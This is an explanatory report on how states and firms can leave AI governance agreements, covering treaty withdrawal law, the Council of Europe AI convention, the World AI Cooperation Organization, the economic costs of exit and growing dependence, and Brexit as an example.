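# Leaving an AI governance agreement: exit rights for states and firms, and the risk of lock-in

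## What it means to leave an AI agreement

An AI governance agreement is any arrangement, binding or not, by which states or companies accept common rules on artificial intelligence. Its drafters have to decide how members can leave. An exit right is a legal permission to do so. Each member wants to be able to leave if the rules prove wrong, but wants the others to stay even when staying no longer suits them. These wishes conflict because one clause usually has to cover every member.

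The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, likens an exit clause to an insurance policy. It makes joining a treaty less risky, so more states ratify and they accept deeper obligations than they otherwise would. Once the treaty is in force, however, a government under economic or political pressure may be tempted to quit, or credibly threaten to. Because everyone knows this in advance, even states that want to cooperate have less reason to spend money on compliance. But if leaving is too onerous, the negotiators may never reach agreement, or the members may break the rules in large numbers when compliance proves more expensive than they expected. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) adds that a strict clause deters states that were never serious about complying, while a lenient one gives a lawful way out to members who would otherwise become habitual violators.

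Members of an AI agreement would have good reason to want the right to leave as insurance. Many proposed treaties would regulate AI models above a set amount of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold would also become outdated, since better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. Two researchers cited in the review want regulators to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Members would also have reason to fear that others will leave. Scholefield and colleagues give competition between states, which could lead to neglect of safety, as one reason for an international agreement, and a major AI power's exit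 could revive that competition.

Several kinds of AI agreement exist or are under discussion at the end of 2026. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human-rights organisation, has a convention on AI open for signature. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, of which only the European Union had ratified it. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia as a founder, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia and Brazil. Some governments have formed coalitions around the chip supply chain. Leaders issue joint statements, such as the Bletchley Declaration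 of 2023. The European Union's AI Act is binding regional law. Companies make their own pledges, and researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Exit terms have received little attention in AI governance. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, found that most proposals for new AI institutions lack a detailed analysis of treaty design. The evidence on leaving therefore comes mainly from older treaties on trade, arms, human rights and the environment.

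### The ways out

Withdrawal is one member's lawful departure from a treaty that continues for the others. Some treaties call it denunciation, and Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, uses the two words interchangeably. (If a treaty has only two parties, the departure of one ends it for both.)

Termination ends a treaty for all its members. Enough withdrawals can cause termination. For example, the 1952 Convention on the Political Rights of Women ceases to be in force if withdrawals leave it with fewer than six parties.

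Suspension temporarily halts some or all of a treaty's obligations without ending the treaty, either by collective decision or in response to another member's serious breach. Non-renewal takes even less action, because a treaty with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless its members renew it. A state that wants to leave can wait and then decline to renew.

An escape clause lets a member temporarily suspend particular obligations without leaving the agreement, usually under stated conditions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, had an escape clause that let governments temporarily raise trade barriers when unforeseen imports were seriously injuring domestic producers. Governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994.

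Quiet non-compliance is a breach. The state stops doing what it promised, tells nobody and keeps its place at the table.

Scholars of international relations have often called both withdrawal and breach "defection". Helfer argues that this is a mistake, because the consequences differ. A state that withdraws must announce that it is leaving. Once its departure takes effect, the other members cannot bring it before the treaty's tribunal for later noncompliance or use the treaty's own sanctions against it, although it is still responsible for earlier violations. In exchange, it gives up its membership, whereas a state that cheats keeps its delegates and its influence over future rules but risks being caught.

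A government that could cheat in secret may still choose to leave openly, partly because, as Helfer argues, a public departure can challenge a rule, put pressure on the other members or satisfy a constituency at home in ways that cheating cannot. Leaving openly may also do less harm to the government's reputation for keeping its word. An exit clause affects only members who would rather leave than cheat, and there will be more of them where inspectors can find violations. In an AI agreement, rules on training compute are fairly promising for inspection because training depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. Members would probably have less reason to use the exit clause to escape rules on less visible matters, such as how a laboratory uses a model internally.

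### Permission to leave and the ability to leave

Legal permission to leave an agreement is worth little to a member that lacks the practical ability to do so. A member has that ability if it could withstand the consequences of leaving and manage outside the agreement, even if the text does not permit it to leave.

Indonesia was able to leave the United Nations in 1965 without a clear right to do so. The UN Charter contains no withdrawal clause, partly because Germany, Italy, Japan and others had used their right to withdraw from the League of Nations before the Second World War. Indonesia returned within a few years and, Helfer recounts, accepted the UN's description of its absence as a temporary pause in participation. The law did not prevent the departure, but it shaped how everyone described it afterwards.

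In the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities wanted developing countries to accept a broad new package of trade obligations. The two withdrew from the old GATT, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new World Trade Organization, which required members to accept the whole package. Developing countries were formally free to refuse, but the old arrangement no longer included two of the most important markets, and Helfer describes the manoeuvre as forcing them to accept. These countries were deciding whether to join an agreement, but a member deciding whether to leave has to make the same comparison between membership and its outside option, meaning what it would have if it left or never joined.

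Even a state that can manage without an agreement usually loses something by leaving it. Averell Schmidt, who built a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations, found that after a withdrawal the other members of the treaty ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years. That is a real penalty for a lawful act, but hardly a prohibitive one. Because the figure is an average over treaties of every kind, it is a weak guide to the effects of leaving an AI agreement that a member depended on for its chips.

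The withdrawal clause lets drafters control only whether a party is allowed to leave. A party's practical ability to leave may depend more on other provisions, such as those on shared facilities or access to technology.

### Exit and voice

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman named exit and voice as the two basic choices open to a dissatisfied member of any group. Tufts University's short guide to the book, also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, defines exit as leaving the group, and voice as saying what should change and trying to persuade the other members or the leaders.

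In a later essay also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled assuming that exit generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty was present, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. That assumption fits a shopper changing brands reasonably well, but not a state leaving a treaty. Besides anything else it loses, the state gives up most of its voice, because it can no longer send delegates to the treaty's conferences or appoint its nationals to the monitoring bodies. If the remaining members write rules that affect it, as the members of an AI agreement easily might, it will have to argue its case as a non-member.

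Threatening to leave can also give a member more influence over an agreement's rules. The United States once gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability, in order to get the liability rules changed. It cancelled the notice before the departure took effect, once it had what it wanted. In 1984 it left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body, and returned in 2003 after the organisation had dealt with its complaints. Such tactics suit a large member whose money and support the others would miss, but the others might simply let a small state leave.

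Having a say in an agreement's rules can also reduce the need for exit. Under one of the treaties that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the members would meet at least once a year in Geneva to reconsider the compute threshold. A state has less reason to insist on an easy way out if it expects the meeting to correct a badly set threshold, but it will still want the exit right if it expects to lose every vote there.

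States also have options between arguing within an agreement and leaving it. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI governance to consist of many overlapping institutions with none in charge, and they warn that this gives dissatisfied states more scope to shop among forums or create rival ones. Iceland formally withdrew from the international whaling convention in 1992, set up a separate commission with other pro-whaling states, and rejoined the convention ten years later. With AI, a government could instead shift its effort from one body to another without ever filing a notice of withdrawal.

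### Why states and firms stand differently

A state that is party to a treaty has consented to its rules and holds any exit right in the text. Companies ordinarily are not parties, and the rules reach them through the states where they operate. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), for example, each state that joins must address the risks arising from private companies' AI, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking other appropriate measures. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the European Union declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act.

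A company that dislikes the result cannot file a notice of withdrawal. It can stop doing business in the European Union or lobby for a change in the law. Even if the European Union withdrew from the convention, the AI Act would still bind the company until legislators repealed it. Conversely, a state could change how the convention affects its companies while remaining a full member, because governments may amend their declarations at any time.

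The other way a firm takes on obligations is by making a promise. Klein and Patrick record that in July 2023 seven leading AI companies agreed with the Biden administration to voluntary safeguards, including security testing. Unless such a promise is in a contract, or a law attaches consequences to breaking it, a company can abandon it at any time without an exit right, and is deterred only by how customers, staff and governments would respond. Klein and Patrick also expect some future bodies to admit technology companies as formal members alongside governments. A firm in such a body would be in much the same position as a state, with a seat to lose and possibly a withdrawal clause to use.

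### Two meanings of "locked in"

"Locked in" has two meanings that a drafter needs to distinguish. In the everyday sense, a member is locked in when it has made a promise that it cannot drop at will. Such commitments are ordinary and are much of the point of a treaty. In the stronger sense, lock-in means that an institution or its values become very hard to change for a very long time.

The difference lies largely in who can still change the agreement. Helfer notes that under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties between states, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent. A ban on withdrawal therefore stops members from leaving alone but not from ending the treaty together. The American lease of Guantánamo Bay is a harsh example. Under a 1934 treaty, it continues until both countries agree to change or end it, provided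 the United States does not abandon the base. Cuba has been unable to end the lease alone for more than ninety years. But the two governments could end it at any time by agreement, and the United States could end it by leaving, so the lease continues only because the United States chooses to keep it.

Lock-in would mean that the members had lost this joint power too, in practice if not in law. They, or the governments that succeed them, could not leave, change the rules or replace the people who make them. In Hirschman's terms, the membership as a whole would have lost both exit and voice.

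The wording of a withdrawal clause is a poor measure of the risk of lock-in. Suppose one AI agreement forbids withdrawal for ten years but lets its members rewrite any rule at an annual meeting. Suppose another allows withdrawal on three months' notice, but a single body that chooses its own successors controls the chips every member depends on. The first is a strict commitment, but members of the second are much closer to lock-in, despite their far more generous exit right.

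## Finding out whether a state may lawfully leave

A government can find out whether it may lawfully leave an AI agreement by working through four questions in order. An early answer often makes the later questions unnecessary.

1. Is the instrument legally binding? If not, the government can stop following it at any time.
2. Is it in force for this state? A government that has signed a treaty but not ratified it can usually just decline to ratify.
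3. Does it have a withdrawal clause? If so, the government follows the clause.
4. If it has no clause, do the default rules of treaty law allow withdrawal anyway?

The default rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and France and India are not parties either. But courts and governments treat many of its rules as customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined the convention. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has largely treated the rules on breach and changed circumstances this way. It is less settled whether the rule on treaties without a withdrawal clause is customary law.

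### Whether the instrument is binding

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had set up a channel for talks on AI's risks and benefits (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Two months later, in Shenzhen, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

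Neither outcome looks like a treaty. Either government could change its position without notice, and the other would have no legal claim against it, though it might well drop its own restraint in response. The analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation between the two countries was unlikely any time soon, so for a while the two may have only statements of this kind to withdraw from.

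A document with a modest title can still be binding. In 1994 the ICJ held that the signed minutes of a meeting of Gulf foreign ministers were a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make one. In 1974 it held France to public statements that its nuclear tests in the atmosphere would end, although France had made them on its own and no other state had formally accepted them. In both cases the court asked whether the words, in their context, amounted to a commitment. A statement that neither country will deploy a system able to launch a strike without human approval would come closer to a commitment than a statement that humans should control military AI, which expresses a view. Drafters who want to avoid making a treaty usually write that the document is not legally binding, and prefer "participants will" to "parties shall".

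### Whether the treaty is in force for the state

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but no government can withdraw from it until it enters into force. That requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three. No other signatory had ratified by late October. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more had ratified the next day, the earliest possible date would have been 1 February 2027.

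The other twenty signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, do not have to carry out the convention. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and only until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. In 2002, the United States sent the UN Secretary-General a short letter saying that it did not intend to join the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court. The European Union has ratified the AI convention, so it has a similar duty under customary law until the convention enters into force, unless that is unduly delayed.

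The duty is weak for this convention, because it is hard to think of an act that would defeat a general commitment to respect human rights when using AI. It would matter more under a treaty that capped the size of training runs. A signatory that rushed to finish an oversized run before the cap took effect might well be defeating the treaty's purpose.

Some treaties also provide for signatories to apply them provisionally before ratification, which would be tempting in an urgent AI agreement. A signatory then has binding obligations, but it can normally end them by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party.

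A government should also check that the treaty covers the activity it is worried about. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. A government worried only about its defence work may therefore have no need to leave.

### Following a withdrawal clause

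Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. A treaty's conditions for withdrawal can be demanding. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires a departing state to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision, and governments still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid.

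Article 35 of the Council of Europe convention is about as permissive as an exit clause can be. Any party may denounce the convention at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the Secretary General received the notification.

Suppose the convention were already in force and the Secretary General received a notice on 10 January 2027. The three months would end on 10 April, and the party would be free on 1 May. A notice received on 31 January would also take effect on 1 May, but one received a day later would take effect on 1 June. The party would have to comply in full until its withdrawal took effect.

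The Vienna Convention adds some formalities. The notice must be in writing. If the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has not signed it, the other parties may ask whoever signed it for proof of authority. The government can revoke the notice at any time before it takes effect. A government must also leave the whole treaty unless the text allows a partial exit, so a party could not use Article 35 to drop the AI convention's rules on remedies and keep the rest. Leaving and rejoining with a reservation against those rules would not work either, because the AI convention permits only one reservation, which concerns the division of powers in federal states.

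A state that leaves the Council of Europe remains a party to the AI convention until it denounces the convention as well. The Conference of the Parties, where the parties meet to oversee the convention, may restrict the participation of a state whose Council membership ended over serious violations of the Council's principles.

### When the treaty has no clause

If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal or termination, the presumption under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention is that members may not leave on their own. A state may still withdraw if it can establish that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. In either case it must give at least twelve months' notice.

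The negotiating record and related texts can be evidence of what the parties meant. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded in 1997 that states cannot leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, partly because the drafters had put a withdrawal clause in the covenant's optional protocol but not in the covenant itself, so the omission was evidently deliberate.

It is harder to settle whether a treaty's nature implies a right to leave. Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who prepared early drafts of these rules for the UN's International Law Commission, proposed in 1963 to list the kinds of treaty that imply such a right. He included treaties on technical cooperation and those that found international organisations, but not disarmament treaties. Under his proposal, members could leave an agreement to share AI safety research, but not one to halt the development of superintelligence,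 which looks more like disarmament. The list was left out of the final text, so a court could still decide either way.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Article 56 may matter for the World AI Cooperation Organization. After the first 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). One of the eight, Georgia, has also signed the Council of Europe convention, so a state can take part in both.

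By 9 November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to the Chinese state news agency (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Казаков (2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). These later steps suggest that signing alone does not bind a state, even though the Chinese government already calls the signatories founding members. If so, a signatory that changes its mind can simply decline to ratify.

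The withdrawal terms are unknown because searches in English, Chinese and Russian up to early December 2026 found no full text of the agreement. The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), covers the organisation's aims, legal status and headquarters but not withdrawal. Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces their decision, which is a single sentence with no treaty text attached. The full text may be on Russia's official portal of legal acts, which carries the decree accepting the agreement.

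The agreement may well have a withdrawal clause. A Chinese state television report, reprinted in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), lists decision-making and membership among the subjects of the agreement, and founding treaties often put withdrawal terms alongside membership rules.

If there is no withdrawal clause, a member would have a fair case for leaving on twelve months' notice. The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body to which Russia and several of its neighbours belong. This is the kind of technical cooperation Waldock had in mind. Members may also have few obligations to leave behind, since the television report describes the organisation as a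 platform for exchange that will place no unnecessary limits on any country's AI development. But that is the promoters' own account, and only the agreement's text can show whether members have accepted further obligations.

### When another member breaks the rules

A government that wants to leave because another member has cheated can rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention only if the breach is "material", meaning that a state has repudiated the treaty without legal grounds or violated a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The injured party may then terminate a two-party treaty, but if there are more parties, the others can expel the violator or end the treaty only by unanimous agreement.

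If one member of a larger treaty commits a material breach, another member acting alone can suspend its own obligations but cannot end them. A member specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. A member may suspend its obligations towards everyone only if the breach radically changes the position of every other member. The International Law Commission drafted this last rule with disarmament treaties in mind. The rule would probably also cover an agreement to halt large training runs, since a single secret run could put every other member at a disadvantage or in danger.

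The member could then resume training, but it would still be a party to the treaty. It would also have to be right about the breach, and a breach may be hard to prove if the evidence comes from spies. It would normally have to notify the other parties of its reasons and wait three months for objections, unless the case were especially urgent. If another party objected, they would have to seek a peaceful settlement.

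### Whether a sudden AI advance would release a member

A sudden advance in AI could mean that the agreement no longer makes sense to one of its members, even if nobody has cheated. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

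The ICJ has never released a state on this ground. The nearest thing to a success came in 1998, when the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia after war broke out there.

An AI treaty might limit training runs to a set amount of compute, and a new algorithm might then let developers build a superintelligent system with far less than the limit allows. That change would surely be fundamental. A government could perhaps show that the members had all consented on the assumption that dangerous systems need enormous amounts of compute, especially if the preamble said so. But it would probably fail on the other two conditions.

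Rapid progress in AI is the reason for such agreements, so a state would struggle to call it unforeseen. The preamble of the Council of Europe convention refers to "accelerating developments in science and technology", and its parties are to exchange information about significant technological developments and consider amendments. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's attempt to escape a treaty to build dams on the Danube, which it had made with Czechoslovakia and which by then bound Slovakia. Hungary had argued, among other things, that environmental knowledge had advanced. The court replied that such advances were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had provisions for adapting to them. Those opposing a member's exit could say the same about almost any AI treaty with a review procedure.

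The condition about obligations is at least as much of an obstacle. In a 1973 dispute over Iceland's fishing limits, the ICJ held that the change must make performance "something essentially different" from what the state originally undertook. After the new algorithm, the compute limit would be less useful but exactly as easy to obey as before. A government that fears falling behind a rival outside the treaty has a serious problem, but its obligations under the treaty are the same.

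A government would have a better case if the advance made compliance much more work. A treaty might require members to inspect every computer that can train a dangerous model, when only a few dozen data centres can. If ordinary laptops later could too, members would have to inspect hundreds of millions of homes. That would arguably transform the duty radically, but the government would still have to explain why nobody had foreseen the change, when researchers have warned for years that better algorithms would make compute thresholds obsolete.

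In an emergency, a government might also plead necessity. This doctrine of customary law can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. But the treaty remains in force, and the duty to comply returns once the danger passes. A state that expects to need a fast exit after an AI breakthrough should negotiate one in advance, because the default rules are unlikely to provide it.

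### What a departing state still owes

A state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty before the withdrawal took effect, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise.

Japan, for example, is not a member of the Council of Europe, so if it ratified the AI convention, it would have to contribute to the costs of the Conference of the Parties. If it later withdrew with effect from 1 May 2027, it would still owe any contribution due by that date, and other parties could still hold it responsible for violations in April. It would not have to submit reports due in June. Each party's first report is due within two years of joining, so a state could join the convention and leave without having to report.

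Other law also continues to apply after a state leaves, including any national laws it passed to implement the convention. A European state that left the AI convention would still be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and a court could still find that its police had used facial recognition unlawfully.

### Who may decide at home

International law generally lets other members rely on a notice of withdrawal from a president, prime minister or foreign minister. National law determines whether that person had the right to send it, and in the United States the question remains unsettled. The US Constitution requires the president to get the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty, but has no provision on leaving one. Modern presidents have usually withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members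 of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court had the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who held the power to end the treaty.

A law Congress passed in December 2023 forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on whether that is constitutional. In 2020 the Justice Department argued that Congress could not even require the president to notify it before withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on surveillance flights. The Senate could consent to an AI treaty on condition that the president seek its approval before leaving, but a president might well ignore the condition, and it is uncertain whether a court would intervene. Other members should therefore assume that a president may be able to withdraw the United States alone.

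Elsewhere the legislature may have a firmer role. South Africa's government gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled the following February that the government needed parliament's approval first. The government revoked the notice in March, which it could do only because the treaty's one-year notice period was still running. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a three-month notice period, under which the court's ruling might have come too late.

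China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify and abrogate important treaties. The Standing Committee ratified the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in November 2026, so it would also decide whether China leaves it.

### Why an EU member cannot leave the AI Act alone

No European Union member state appears on the Dutch Treaty Database's list of signatories to the Council of Europe convention. The Union joined in its own name, and under the EU's founding treaties its international agreements bind its members. If Poland, for example, wanted to leave the convention, it could not withdraw by itself and would have to persuade the EU's institutions to denounce it. Even that would change little within the Union, because under the convention EU members already apply EU rules in their dealings with one another.

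The main such rules are in the AI Act. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state and takes precedence over conflicting national law. It has no withdrawal clause for states. If a government stopped applying it, the European Commission could take the government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

A member state that objects to the EU's AI Act can try to have it changed or repealed. That takes a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and, in the Council, normally the votes of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Otherwise the state would have to leave the EU, as the United Kingdom did. Even then, its companies would have to follow the Act when they sold AI systems in the EU, because the Act covers providers wherever they are based.

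Two members, Ireland and Denmark, are exempt from a few of the Act's rules on police use of AI, such as some of those on biometric identification. They are exempt because they negotiated opt-outs from EU justice policy in the 1990s, long before the Act existed.

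## Working out whether a member could afford to leave

A government that may lawfully leave an AI agreement still has to work out whether leaving would do it any good. It would if:

*value of being outside − cost of getting out > value of staying*

The two values include everything the government cares about, such as safety, defence and control over its own rules, as well as income. The cost of getting out is what it pays once to move, for example to replace suppliers and rewrite software. A yearly loss, such as a higher price for chips, instead lowers the value of being outside. It is easy to count such a loss twice, which makes leaving look worse than it is.

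Suppose membership is worth $10 billion a year to a country, being outside would be worth $12 billion a year, and leaving would cost $30 billion up front. Ignoring interest, staying would bring in $100 billion over ten years, while leaving would bring in $90 billion after that cost. Over twenty years, staying would bring in $200 billion and leaving would bring in $210 billion. The country would break even after fifteen years, which is further ahead than most governments plan.

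A country that would gain from leaving in the long run may still be unable to leave in practice. If it can raise only $15 billion for the move, or if its hospitals and banks would lose essential software for six months during the move, it can't reach the gain that would come after year fifteen. A rich country might be able to leave easily but have no reason to.

The value of leaving also depends on how the other members respond. If a small state left an agreement to halt large training runs, the others would probably carry on, and it would keep most of the protection without the obligations. If the United States or China left, the agreement would probably collapse. Either of them should therefore compare membership with an unrestrained race, which could be much worse than being the only country outside the agreement.

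### Filling in the terms

A government should check whether its chip supply depends on membership. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on H200 chips from the American company Nvidia, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence think tank. The first started late because Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence in 2024, before the United States had an AI coalition for it to join. Such a licence doesn't lapse when a country leaves a coalition, but the government that grants it can refuse the next one. Chips already in the country would normally keep working unless the supplier could disable them, but they would soon be out of date.

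Access to cloud computing and frontier models (the most capable ones) can disappear faster. A country that rents computing power over the internet, or sends its questions to a model on a developer's servers, keeps nothing when the provider ends the service. But it loses only the difference in value between that service and the best substitute, so the loss may be tolerable if the substitute can do nine-tenths of the same work.

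An agreement might also affect trade by having its members accept each other's safety tests. A departing state's companies would then have to repeat the tests for each market. The effect of leaving on security ties is harder to estimate. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so either would have to consider whether leaving an American-led AI agreement would weaken the American commitment to defend it, even if no text connects the agreement to defence.

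Technical staff are easy to forget because treaties don't mention them. AI engineers tend to go where there is computing power. A country that lost its chips could also lose the engineers it needed to build a replacement, and training new engineers would take years.

Retaliation is the most uncertain item. Schmidt found only a mild drop in new agreements after withdrawals. But China used its near-monopolies over critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war that President Trump began in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report. A member can include this risk by multiplying the damage by its probability, so a 20% chance of losing $50 billion adds $10 billion to the cost of leaving. This average understates the risk for a country that could not survive a $50 billion loss.

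### Why an exit right loses value over time

Suppose a country with a modest cloud industry and its own national laboratory joins an AI agreement. The other members offer cheaper computing and better models, so its ministries and companies switch to them. The domestic cloud firm loses customers and closes, and the laboratory's best engineers move abroad. Programmers write new software for the group's chips, and regulators adopt the group's test formats. After ten years, the country can still withdraw on three months' notice. That might have been enough time to return to domestic suppliers in the first year, but those suppliers no longer exist.

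The cost of leaving has risen and the value of being outside has fallen. If the country in the earlier example had waited until moving cost $60 billion and being outside was worth only $9 billion a year, it would never have recovered the cost of leaving, even though the exit clause had not changed.

Kazakhstan is at an early stage of this process. In June 2026 its AI ministry signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at the coal town of Ekibastuz. RUSI reports plans for a $10 billion investment and 100,000 Nvidia processors. Construction has begun, and the minister hopes to bring 186 megawatts of capacity into use in 2027. Each stage will add jobs and power lines, along with software suited to Nvidia's chips.

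Some benefits of membership make a country more independent. Engineers who train abroad and come home could later staff a domestic industry, and a data centre inside the country is harder to cut off than a rented service in another country. A government that wants to remain able to leave in practice should therefore prefer benefits it would keep afterwards.

Local opposition may also stop a dependence from forming, and a technology hub is much cheaper to abandon before it is built. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested in November 2026 against a proposed American-led hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

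### Brexit as a measured case

No state has yet left an AI agreement that it depended on, so the evidence on the cost of leaving comes from other exits. The best-measured is Brexit, the United Kingdom's departure from the European Union. Article 50 of the EU's founding treaty gave the UK a clear right to leave by giving notice, and allowed two years for negotiation. The UK voted to leave in June 2016, gave notice in March 2017 and left on 31 January 2020, keeping its old trading terms until the end of that year. The trade deal that followed imposes no tariffs or quotas, but British companies are outside the EU's single market and its common rules for products and services.

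In *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) estimated that by 2025 Brexit had made the British economy 6% to 8% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and employment and productivity each 3% to 4% lower. They first estimated that investment was 12% to 18% lower, then narrowed the range to 12% to 13% in a revised version.

The overall figure comes from two comparisons. The first compares the UK's growth after the referendum with that of 33 other countries, averaged in five different ways. The second uses a monthly survey of British firms to compare those that sold much of their output to the EU or employed many EU workers before 2016 with those that had few such ties. If the closely tied firms did worse after the vote, Brexit was probably the reason.

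The country comparison gave the larger loss, about 8% of GDP per head, according to *Measuring Brexit's Economic Toll on the United Kingdom*, a summary from NBER, the American research institute that published the paper. That comparison cannot fully separate the effects of Brexit from those of the Covid-19 pandemic. The comparison of firms separates them better but probably understates the damage, because Brexit also hurt firms with no EU ties when their customers and suppliers had less money to spend.

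In *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, the economist Julian Jessop accepts that Brexit did some harm but thinks the 8% figure is far too high. One of the five averages is a "synthetic" UK, a blend of countries that a computer chose because together they matched British growth before 2016. The United States makes up 61% of the blend, which leaves out Germany and France. The American economy has since grown unusually fast, which Jessop attributes to cheap energy, government spending and the AI boom. British GDP per head has grown slightly less than France's and slightly more than Germany's. If the UK were 8% richer, it would have outgrown every large advanced economy except the United States, which Jessop finds hard to believe.

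This is a good objection to the synthetic UK. It is weaker against the simple average, in which the United States is one of 33 countries, and it doesn't apply to the comparison of firms, which uses no foreign countries. Germany and France are imperfect comparisons too, because Brexit raised barriers to their trade with the UK.

Analysts at the European Central Bank put the loss from Brexit at 7.5% of GDP per head, according to Kommersant's *Выход Великобритании из ЕС сократил темпы роста ее экономики на 7,5%* (2026). The UK's budget watchdog expects productivity to be 4% lower in the long run, a figure based on studies of past trade deals. *Revisiting the Effect of Brexit*, by the British research institute NIESR, uses a model of the economy to estimate a loss of 2% to 3% three years after the old trading terms ended. NIESR expects this to reach 5% to 6% by 2035, according to *How Brexit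 is estimated to have hit the UK economy*, a Reuters summary in the Miami Herald. A loss of several per cent seems well supported, with 8% at the high end.

The budget watchdog thought that two-fifths of the damage to productivity had occurred before the new trade deal took effect and brought in new barriers. The rest built up gradually. Economists surveyed around the time of the referendum had forecast an average loss of about 4%. Bloom and colleagues found that forecast roughly right after five years but too low after ten. A government that left an AI agreement might likewise see little harm at the next election and conclude too early that the losses from leaving were small.

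Springford and Spisak (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, estimate that British goods exports to the EU are about 16% lower than they would have been without Brexit. They attribute most of the lost trade to leaving the single market, where members recognise one another's regulation, and less to leaving the customs union. A state that left an AI agreement might likewise lose more if other members stopped recognising its safety tests than if they imposed tariffs.

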